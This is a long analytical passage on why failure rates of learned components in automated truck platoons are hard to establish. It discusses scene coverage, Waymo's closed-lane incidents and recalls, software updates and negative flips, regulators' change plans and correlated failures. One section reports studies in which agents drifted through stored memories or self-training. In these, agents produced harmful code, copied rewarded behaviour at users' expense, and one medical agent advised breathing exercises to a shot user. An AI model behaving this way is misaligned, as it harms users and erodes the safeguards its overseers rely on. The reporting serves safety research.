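Makers of automated vehicles usually state an operational domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work, and then check how much of it their data cover. Covering the domain is hard because conditions occur in combination. Suppose the platoon's engineers describe each scene by 20 features, including weather, light, road surface and sign condition, and give each feature five possible values. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A fleet that recorded a million scenes a day, never repeating a combination, would need about 260,000 years to record them all. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe the general rule, often called the curse of dimensionality, that the amount of data needed to represent a problem grows exponentially with the number of variables.

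This calculation overstates the problem. Most of the 95 trillion combinations will hardly ever occur, and some, such as heavy snow at 30 degrees, are practically impossible. A million scenes can cover at most one combination in 95 million, but the unseen share can still be only 0.05 per cent because it weights each combination by how often it occurs, whereas coverage counts them all equally.

A well-known shortcut in testing ordinary software is to cover all pairs of conditions instead of all combinations. Twenty features with five values each have only 4,750 pairs of values, and each scene contains 190 of them. Three hundred scenes with randomly chosen values would very probably include every pair. The shortcut works if failures come from one or two conditions, such as snow and low sun, but it can miss a failure that needs snow, low sun and a bent sign together. Road recordings are far from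 a random choice of values, so engineers would probably have to stage many of the rarer pairs on a test track.

Including each pair of conditions once is also a low standard. A single picture of a snowy sign in low sun covers the pair, but would hardly be enough to teach the network what to do or to measure how often it fails.

### Extrapolation in high dimensions

Some people argue that the problem is worse than any count of types suggests, because a learned component is reliable only when it interpolates between its training examples, and almost every real input lies beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, provide the main support for the second claim. They count a new input as interpolation if it is a weighted average of training examples, and as extrapolation otherwise. With one variable, such as temperature,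 any value between the coldest and hottest training examples is interpolation. With more than about 100 variables, they argue, a new input almost never counts as interpolation, and even a small colour picture has thousands of variables.

A model may have to extrapolate even when its training data include each condition separately. Suppose a scene has two features, snow and fog, each either 0 or 1. The training data contain clear weather (0, 0), snow alone (1, 0) and fog alone (0, 1). The weighted averages of these three points fill a triangle, and snow with fog (1, 1) lies outside it, so handling that combination requires extrapolation.

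But the component may still be right about an input outside the triangle. If snow and fog each hide part of the sign and the network has learned to read the digits from whatever remains, it may cope well with both together. If it relies on the sign's outline in snow and on the contrast of its digits in fog, it may fail when snow and fog together obscure both. Successful models extrapolate nearly all the time by this definition, so Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun doubt that it is a useful indicator of how well a model generalises.

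There is good evidence that large models can generalise beyond a narrow training set. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, with an older network trained on ImageNet. Both labelled about 76 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network's accuracy fell to 25 per cent, while CLIP's fell only to 60 per cent. Part of CLIP's advantage may be that the internet is full of sketches, in which case they were not very novel for it. The larger training set would then have widened the range of familiar images, which is still useful to an engineer, but performance would still depend on whether an image was familiar.

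Current driving systems provide more direct evidence. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Nearly every camera image from those rides must be extrapolation in the geometric sense, and the cars handle nearly all of them. The geometric argument therefore adds little to premise 2. A difference between a new scene and the old ones matters only if it affects the right answer, and the geometry does not show whether it does.

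Fernández Llorca and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on causality, say that a system must model causes, not just associations, to perform well when the data distribution changes. A network that associates 30 speed-limit signs with housing estates will do badly when a 30 sign appears at motorway roadworks, but one that reads the digits will be fine. Learning causes from data is difficult, they add, because it requires data from several settings and the ability to intervene and see what changes.

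### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV described "recurrent incursions" into construction zones that earlier corrections had not stopped. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

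Road crews often close freeway lanes, with much the same signs and cones, and a company with Waymo's mileage must have recorded a great many closures. It is therefore not obvious what was novel in this case, though it looks like a typical failure in a novel situation.

Waymo described thirteen similar incidents from the spring in more detail in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form it submitted to the US road-safety regulator. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo wrote that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

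The "and/or" matters because the two causes have different remedies. If the cars failed to recognise the zones, the novelty may have been in the arrangement. The cones themselves would have been familiar, but perhaps not cones spaced that way, at night, beside moving traffic. The Phoenix and Bay Area incidents also show that scenes can be hard to sort into types. A regulator would call both "entering a closed construction zone", but a ramp with a sign across it and an empty lane behind a row of cones may be quite different inputs for the software. After Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' response to closures, but the May incidents still happened.

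If the cars recognised the zones but gave priority to avoiding another hazard, everything they saw may have been familiar, but the conflict between staying out of the closed lane and avoiding that hazard was rare. More pictures of cones would do little to resolve that conflict. The designers would have to decide which aim comes first, and if the behaviour is learned, they would need examples of drivers who waited behind a hazard instead of using the empty lane.

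A third possibility is that nothing was novel in either sense. A fleet of almost 4,000 cars passes many closures, and a component that handled 99.9 per cent of them correctly would still produce occasional incidents. Waymo's form omits the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate the error rate from it. But the thirteen incidents took place on only three days, seven of them on a single day, and unrelated errors would rarely cluster like that. More likely, particular closures had some feature that caused one car after another to fail. If so, the thirteen incidents are closer to three independent observations than to thirteen.

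Waymo updated its software to address both causes. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them a more appropriate priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June, according to NHTSA's record. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) nevertheless reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and Wilkins reports that three more cars entered a coned-off lane a few days later. The DMV dates the three-car incident it recorded to the day before that update, so either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes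 and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

According to Koopman's commentary on the June recall, *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, two earlier problems followed the same sequence: driving into flooded areas and passing stopped school buses. Each time, Waymo made a quick fix, kept operating, had further incidents and eventually issued a recall. The flood recall covered about 3,800 cars and followed an incident in San Antonio in which an empty car drove into a flooded lane (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). Floods are rare on any given street, but school buses are about as ordinary as closures.

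Koopman asks whether the fixes are hard because Waymo has switched to end-to-end machine learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions. The recall form doesn't show whether this is the reason, but it is plausible. Engineers can edit an explicit rule about cones, but to change learned behaviour they add examples, retrain the system, and then have to find out which other closures the correction extends to.

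The case is evidence that Waymo could not tell in June which closures its cars would enter in the autumn, even after it had logged more than 270 million driverless miles and studied thirteen incidents. It does not establish that Waymo's cars are dangerous overall, which is a question about crash rates.

### More data and simulated scenes

The unseen share falls as the data grow, at a speed that depends on how many rare types of scene there are. If roads presented a fixed set of a few thousand types, none of them extremely rare, a large fleet would soon meet them all and the unseen share would drop to almost nothing. Suppose instead that new types keep appearing, and that the number seen exactly once grows with the square root of the number of scenes. If a million scenes contain 500 such types, 100 million contain 5,000. The unseen share then falls from 0.05 per cent to 0.005 per cent, so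 a hundred times as much data reduces it by a factor of ten. Engineers can find out which pattern they have by plotting the estimated unseen share as the collection grows.

Engineers can use simulation to create rare scenes instead of waiting for them to happen. For example, they can cover the left or right half of an 80 speed-limit sign with snow, add low sun, and produce 10,000 labelled versions within a day. They can also simulate scenes that would be too dangerous to stage on a real road.

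Training on simulated scenes can make a component's error rate more predictable as well as lower. Suppose it reduces the sign reader's error rate on novel scenes from 20 to 5 per cent, with no change on familiar ones. If 5 per cent of real scenes are novel, the overall error rate falls from 1.1 to about 0.35 per cent. The overall rate also depends less on the unknown mix of novel and familiar scenes. Before the extra training, it was about nine times higher with 5 per cent novel scenes than with 0.1 per cent, and afterwards it is only about three times higher. If the component did equally well on novel and familiar scenes, the mix would not affect the error rate. This is the best argument against premise 2, because engineers can make a component more predictable by improving how it generalises, even if they never learn what the mix will be.

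It is hard to confirm that the improvement is real. A simulator produces the kinds of scene that somebody thought to build into it. A team that designed simulated closures after the Phoenix incidents might have produced thousands of closed ramps but no row of cones with gaps wide enough to drive through. Simulated pictures also differ from camera pictures in small ways, so moving from the simulator to the road is itself a distribution shift, and engineers need pictures of real snowy signs to check how much of the improvement remains. The engineers also choose how many snowy signs the simulator produces, so they can't use it to find out how often such signs occur on a particular motorway. They have to get that frequency from weather records and road recordings, which describe past winters.

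Another option is to shrink the operational domain until the data cover it. The platoon could run only in daylight, in dry weather, on one stretch of motorway that a survey vehicle checks every morning. The DMV restricted Waymo in a similar way when it withdrew permission to drive on freeways but still allowed driving on city streets. Koopman warns that temporary operating restrictions are hard to carry out because companies have to keep track of every hazard as it arises. The trucks would also need to detect when the weather had worsened or they had reached an unplanned closure, and that task can involve novel situations too.

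How far premise 2 holds therefore depends on the setting. A warehouse robot that sees the same aisles every day may meet few new scenes, and its engineers can check this by counting the types of scene that have appeared only once. The premise is much harder to avoid on an open motorway. The platoon's engineers can estimate the sign reader's error rate for last year's roads quite well, but they do not know how different next winter's roads will be.

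## Systems that change after they are tested

Premise 3 is that the system changes after engineers test it, so an error rate measured in January may not describe the network the trucks are running in March. The system can change in several ways, some of which leave more of the earlier evidence valid than others.

A component that learns during operation keeps adjusting its parameters. A braking controller, for example, might learn from each stop how well the tyres grip. Its maker chooses the learning rule, but nobody approves the individual adjustments, and two trucks that left the factory identical will behave differently after a month on different roads.

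In periodic retraining, engineers at the maker's premises add the winter's recordings to the training data, train a new network and release it on a known date. A fleet-wide software update may include such a network, but it can also change ordinary code, maps or settings.

A software agent's behaviour can change even when the weights of its underlying model, the model's adjustable numbers, stay fixed. For example, a dispatching agent built on a language model might keep notes on past journeys and read them before it assigns the next one, so its decisions can change as the notes accumulate.

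| Kind of change | What changes | Who controls it | Which evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during operation | The component's numbers, separately in each unit | The maker sets the learning rule, but nobody approves each step | Hardware data, and proofs that hold for every value the learning can reach |
| Periodic retraining | Nearly all of the network's numbers at once | The maker | Hardware data, and the test cases but not their results |
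| Fleet update | Code, maps, settings or networks | The maker, though owners may choose the date | Results for parts that do not depend on the change |
| Stored memory or context | The text the model reads before it acts | Users, other agents and the agent itself | Results for the model with the memory it had during the test |

### Why a test result belongs to a version

When engineers change ordinary code, they can often trace which other parts depend on the changed lines and keep the test results for the parts that don't. Retraining changes nearly all of a network's weights, so they can't keep the earlier results for any part of it. Five training runs of the sign reader could produce networks that have equal test scores but behave very differently in snow. Retraining is in effect a sixth run, so the new network could also behave differently in snow, even if its test score stays the same.

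A version also includes the safeguards around the network. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, points out that updating a component can upset the calibration of the monitor that checks it, or make the component incompatible with the filter that blocks unsafe commands. Suppose the truck slows down whenever the sign reader's confidence drops below 70 per cent. If the retrained network reports 90 per cent confidence even when it misreads a sign, this safeguard will stop working, although nobody has changed it. The survey therefore recommends testing the new component together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

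Some of the evidence gathered before a change is still useful. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a continuous assurance case, which links each safety claim to its evidence and the assumptions behind it. A claim about the platoon's stopping distance might depend on both brake tests and sign-reading tests. If engineers install a new sign reader, the brake tests remain valid, but the sign-reading tests have to be repeated. Engineers can use the assurance case to identify which tests to repeat, but they still have to estimate the new version's failure rate.

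### One bad update in a hundred

Suppose the tested version fails at most once per million kilometres. An update has a 1 per cent chance of bringing in a fault that causes one failure per thousand kilometres, which is 1,000 per million. Taking the old version at its limit, the expected rate after the update is

1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 failures per million kilometres

The expected rate is eleven times as high, although the update is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. More testing of the old version cannot reduce it much, because nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the update is harmful. To keep the expected rate down to 2 per million, the engineers would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that the update was harmless.

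The 1 per cent might come from the maker's release history. If 2 of the last 200 updates contained a fault this bad, the best estimate is 1 per cent, but the true chance could plausibly be from 0.12 to 3.6 per cent. The expected rate would then be between about 2 and 37 per million. Even this range assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the maker has just switched to a new kind of network.

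A short test greatly reduces this risk. A version with this fault would complete 3,000 kilometres without a failure only about one time in twenty. If the update passes, the chance that it contains the fault drops from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the expected rate drops to about 1.5 failures per million kilometres. A fault that triggers less often is more likely to escape the test, but it also causes fewer failures. However often the fault triggers, an initial 1 per cent chance of it adds at most about 1.2 failures per million kilometres to the expected rate once the update has passed this test.

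The 3,000 kilometres must resemble the roads and weather that the trucks will meet, since driving in summer will not reveal a fault that appears only in snow. Frequent updates are another problem. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, a maker that updates weekly has a 41 per cent chance of releasing at least one bad version within a year. If each of the platoon's five makers updates once a month, on different days, any particular combination of versions lasts about six days on average.

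### Updates that fix one thing and break another

Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a network can abruptly lose an old skill when it learns a new one, which they call catastrophic forgetting. A toy sign reader with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. It adds *a* to a picture's score for a round outline and *b* for a digit 8, and reports an 80 sign if the total exceeds 0.7. After the first training, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, so an 80 sign, which has both features, scores 1.

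The maker then trains the reader only on round signs without an 8, which should score 0. Only a affects the scores of these pictures, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b at 0.5. A real 80 sign now scores 0.5, and the reader misses it. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 would have given both kinds of sign the right score, but training on the new pictures could not raise b.

Training on old and new pictures together reduces forgetting but does not rule out negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An average score can hide them. Suppose the sign reader labels 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and an update corrects 70 of its 100 errors but introduces 50 new ones. The score rises from 99.0 to 99.2 per cent. If all 50 new errors mistake a speed limit of 80 for 30, the trucks may well be more dangerous than before.

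In image classification, negative flips are most likely when an update adds categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The new categories can narrow the margin between the right label's score and the next-highest score, so that a slight shift in the scores is enough to change the answer. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes would face this problem whenever a country introduced a new sign.

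Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in language models, which are tasks that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. They compared five pairs of successive versions, each pair from the same model family and each model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer can mark, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Each new version therefore failed at least 8 per cent of the HumanEval problems that the old version had solved.

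The models always output the most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause these flips. Some of the problems may have been borderline for both versions. The models are also small by current standards and worked without an explicit reasoning phase, so the share of flips could be much lower in the best current systems. But the updates were ordinary releases, some of them minor, such as Mistral's from version 0.2 to 0.3.

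Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs of the flips, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities. None worked best across all tasks and updates. They tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old version, but only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. An engineer therefore can't count on being able to use the old version for only the requests that the new one would spoil.

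### Agents that drift as they gain experience

Experience can weaken an agent's safeguards even if nobody retrains it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of real software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then gave it requests for harmful code. Access to the stored strategies lowered the agent's refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and raised the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's weights did not change, and no attacker supplied the strategies.

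In another experiment, they gave seven leading models 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent had a record of success with reassurance, so it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the histories were made for the test, the 60 per cent figure does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, but the result shows that a few stored examples can change what a capable model does.

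*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests covering 36 types of risk, found that agents became substantially less safe when they accumulated a mixture of harmless and misleading memories. Fixed warnings in the agents' instructions were not enough to prevent this.

Memory can drift without any misleading entries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising gradually removes detail. The platoon's dispatching agent might start with the note "in rain, leave 40 metres on the northern section because of standing water". A first summary could shorten this to "leave 40 metres on the northern section", and a later one to "the usual gap is 40 metres". The agent would recommend 40 metres even in snow, when the trucks need more.

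Shao and colleagues saw similar losses when models changed their own weights. In one method, a model invents coding tasks and learns from solving them. Every model they tested this way became less safe, and measurements taken every 10 steps showed a gradual decline over 200 steps of training. A computer-use agent trained on increasingly difficult tasks stopped avoiding phishing websites. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, because success at the new tasks did not depend on caution.

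For an agent with memory, engineers can make old test results apply again by restoring the memory it had during the test. The agent then loses anything useful it has learned since.

### Freezing the system

Premise 3 is false for software that its makers freeze. Medical devices show that AI products can work without learning during operation. In late 2024, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

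But a frozen system goes out of date. *Position* (2026), which favours continual learning after deployment, argues that fixed systems either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. New vehicles, sign designs and roadworks equipment could gradually increase the share of novel scenes and so raise the sign reader's error rate, even though the network has not changed.

Whether freezing is safer than updating depends on how fast the frozen version's failure rate grows. Suppose it starts at 1 per million kilometres and grows by 2 per million each year. After five years it reaches 11, the same as the expected rate straight after an unchecked update. If the updated version completes a 3,000-kilometre test without a failure, its expected rate falls to about 1.5, which the frozen version exceeds after three months.

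By this sum, tested updates are better than both permanent freezing and unsupervised learning. *Position* lists human intervention as a drawback of fixed systems, but that intervention also lets engineers test the new version before it controls a truck. Freezing one truck does not stop its partners from adapting, so its surroundings may change even on an unchanged road.

### Safe ranges and regression tests

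Engineers can let a component learn within limits that they have proved safe. Suppose a truck's controller learns how long a gap to leave to the truck ahead, and engineers have proved from the physics of braking that any gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds is safe under stated conditions. If the controller is limited to that range, the proof still applies whatever gap it learns.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) extends this idea to networks. The method finds a region of parameter values that all satisfy a chosen safety property, and keeps later training inside that region. This is the best available answer to learning during operation, because the safety evidence covers every version in the region rather than a single one. However, it works only for properties that engineers can state and prove. They might do this for a small braking controller, but "reads half-covered signs correctly" has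 no mathematical definition. A narrow safe region could also exclude updates that the component needs as its environment changes.

Regression tests are easier to apply. The maker stores cases that earlier versions handled correctly and checks that each new version still handles them correctly. These tests would catch the 50 misread signs that didn't show up in the average score, if engineers look at individual cases. But *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, describes exhaustive regression testing as impractical because the range of inputs is so large. Cases stored last winter also don't cover conditions that first appeared this winter.

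Makers can then release the update in stages. In a shadow test, the new version runs on the trucks and engineers record its outputs, but the old version still drives. Engineers can see where the two versions disagree without putting anyone at risk, though they cannot see how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's choices. Next, the maker can give the update to a few trucks. If a fleet drives a million kilometres a day, the fault in the earlier example would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day of a full release. If only 1 per cent of the fleet had the update, it would cause about ten, almost certainly enough for the maker to notice and withdraw the update. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends deciding how to respond to bad signs, for example by stopping the learning, restoring an earlier version or narrowing the conditions of use.

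### Change plans approved in advance

Regulators have tried to avoid a full review of every update. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, but federal law allows the plans. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change consistent with the plan needs no new submission if the device remains safe and effective.

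*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update, to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. It also had to do no worse than the old version within subgroups of patients, which directly checked for regressions that an average would hide. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.

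Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The approach also suits some performance targets better than others. A device maker can retest a program on patients whose diagnoses are known and measure the percentage it gets right, but a truck maker cannot drive millions of kilometres before every monthly update.

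Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system makes it a new system that needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes in systems that continue to learn if the maker determined those changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

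These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law follow in 2028. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Road vehicles mostly have their own approval rules, so the Act is more a possible model for the platoon than a law that would govern it.

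For general-purpose models, including the language models behind many agents, the Commission treats the computing used in a modification as one sign of whether it is substantial. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that some modifications need little computing but greatly change a model's behaviour and risks. For example, the coding agent that lost almost half its refusals did so without any retraining.

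Approving each system separately can miss how an update to one affects others that depend on it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital with four AI systems from different makers. One scores each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that score, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the risk-scoring system releases an update that falls within its approved plan and improves accuracy for elderly patients. The same score now means something different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

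The same could happen in the platoon. The third truck's maker might use an approved plan to make the truck brake more gently. The fourth truck's maker tested its software against the old braking, so the software might now react too late. Both makers would have followed the rules, but nobody would have tested the two versions together.

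## How cooperation adds uncertainty

Premise 4 is that nobody can list all the interactions between units, and that the units' failures are not independent. If so, even with a reliable failure rate for each of the five trucks, engineers could not combine those rates into one for the platoon.

Groups of this kind have no overall authority and, according to Kabir and Papadopoulos, no overall specification. A car maker can divide the safety requirements for a whole car among the car's components, but nobody has written safety requirements for connected traffic as a whole.

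Cooperating systems also have little information about their partners. When the third truck broadcasts "speed limit 30", the fourth truck's software has to act on a label from a learned component that the fourth truck's maker has never tested. Kabir and Papadopoulos list limited knowledge of partners and third-party information alongside missing sensors, unreliable measurements and the AI's own errors.

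Even after an incident, the cause can be hard to establish. Sommer suggests that sudden braking could result from a radio outage, lost trust in a partner that behaved unexpectedly, or a hazard judgement that the vehicles had learned together (in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019). Engineers can't count how often each cause occurs unless they can tell them apart.

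### Counting the configurations

Kabir and Papadopoulos say that such groups have infinitely many configurations. That is true if a configuration includes every possible gap, speed and load, but even the software alone gives a large number. Suppose the trucks on a motorway come in eight models, each with three software releases in use, which makes 24 variants. Any variant can take any of the five places in a platoon, and the order matters because each truck responds to the one ahead. The number of configurations is

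24 × 24 × 24 × 24 × 24 = 7,962,624

Testing each combination for an hour would take about 909 years, and a single new release would add another 1.8 million combinations. Engineers can test fewer combinations if they can justify an assumption about how the trucks affect one another.

| Assumption | Cases to test |
|---|---|
| None: any variant can take any place, and the order matters | 7,962,624 |
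| Only the mix of variants matters, not their order | 98,280 |
| Each truck affects only the one directly behind it | 576 |
| Every truck keeps to an agreed interface that is enough to make the group safe | 24 |

Ignoring the order of the machines is reasonable for warehouse robots that all roam the same floor, but not for a platoon, where the last truck has a different job from the first. Testing trucks in pairs is enough if they respond only to their neighbours and effects cannot build up along the line, but in this platoon every truck broadcasts to all the others.

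An agreed interface saves the most work. Because human drivers all follow the same traffic rules, they can share a road with strangers, and an examiner can test each driver separately. But the interface has to cover everything that could go wrong between the trucks.

As with the 95 trillion combinations of road conditions, engineers could estimate the average failure rate without testing every configuration, by taking a random sample of the platoons that actually form. Common configurations would appear in the sample more often than rare ones. But no such sample exists before the trucks go into service, and each new release makes an old sample less representative.

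### Emergent or just unexpected

A group can fail even though every unit meets its own specification. Suppose each truck must keep clear of the truck ahead and brake at most 20 per cent harder than it does. Testers run the trucks in pairs, and they all pass. If every truck uses its full allowance, then

braking of truck n = b × 1.2^(n−1)

where b is the lead truck's braking. If the leader brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the followers brake at 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.1. The last truck brakes twice as hard as the leader, and a car behind it may not stop in time. No truck has broken its specification, because none of the specifications covers the car. In a line of ten trucks, the last would have to brake at 10.3, which is more than lorry tyres can manage even on a dry road.

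A simple remedy is to have every truck brake no harder than the one ahead and keep a gap long enough to absorb the difference in braking. The braking then cannot build up in a line of any length or order. Control engineers call such a line string stable. Twenty-four tests, one for each variant, would then cover this hazard in all 7,962,624 configurations.

Burton and McDermid define a systemic failure as one caused by interactions between components' behaviours, or between the system and its environment. The braking example fits this definition. Their definition of emergent behaviour is stricter and covers only behaviour that cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions. The braking is not emergent in this sense, because it can be predicted with a line of arithmetic.

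Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, says that failures nobody predicted from the components are probably just unexpected, rather than emergent. Some theorists call a behaviour weakly emergent if people can work it out from the parts only by simulating the whole system. Rushby replies that the need for simulation may just reflect the limits of current theories. Phantom traffic jams, which form on busy roads without any obstruction, look emergent, but sophisticated traffic models predict them.

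If Rushby is right, emergence is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, and better models can reduce it. The obstacle for the platoon is then practical. To simulate the whole line, engineers need an accurate model of each truck's software, including how its learned components respond to the other trucks, but rival makers are reluctant to share their designs.

Rushby also explains how a system can fail after engineers have verified its components and their interactions. They may have overlooked a requirement, such as one about the car behind the platoon, or an interaction. For example, they might prove that the second truck stops in time when the leader brakes, and that the leader and the fifth truck exchange map data correctly. If the fifth truck's radio then develops a fault and floods the channel, the leader's braking message arrives late and the second truck may not stop in time. Testing only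 the first two trucks together would not reveal this. According to Rushby, this is why the US aviation regulator certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. A platoon is never complete in that sense, because its members change from one junction to the next.

Rushby's examples include the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The collision-avoidance devices on the two aircraft worked correctly and told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who did not know about those instructions told the first crew to descend, and both aircraft descended.

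### Why failure probabilities do not simply multiply

The probability that two units fail together is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Engineers can use the second unit's ordinary failure rate for the last term only if the two units fail independently. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one object in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, both will miss about one object in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Three independent detectors would all miss about one object in a billion, but if the third has the same weakness as the first two, all three will still miss about one in 10,000.

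Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause need not be a shared part. Suppose snow covers 1 per cent of objects, and each detector misses a tenth of the snowy objects and no others. Each one still misses one object in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in snow are independent of each other, the share of objects that both miss is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 again, because the task becomes hard for both detectors at the same time.

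Learned components can also share flaws through their data. Valiaveedu (2026) argues in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* that risk analysts should treat AI as a dependent failure mode, and that flaws in data or models can affect prediction, detection and monitoring alike. For example, if the platoon's makers trained the sign reader and its monitor on the same pictures, both could fail on the same half-covered sign.

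### Shared mistakes in programs and AI models

Separate teams writing the same program can make the same mistakes, though engineers once hoped that working separately would prevent this. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

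Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs contained the same error. They were supposed to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but they checked the size of the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle can be enormous even though a small one would contain them.

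Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting is good at removing such outliers. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two members were wrong on each input.

Language models also tend to be wrong about the same things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from three models and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 for 15 small models estimating quantities, or about 0.65 on measures that a few extreme questions cannot distort. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports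 that more accurate models make more similar errors. An engineer who picks the most accurate component for each truck may therefore end up with components whose errors are more alike.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

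Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Suppose two detectors each fail half the time, independently. A third could fail exactly when the first two both fail or both work, or exactly when only one of them fails. Either way, it fails half the time and any two detectors fail together a quarter of the time, so the correlations between pairs are the same. But all three fail together a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second.

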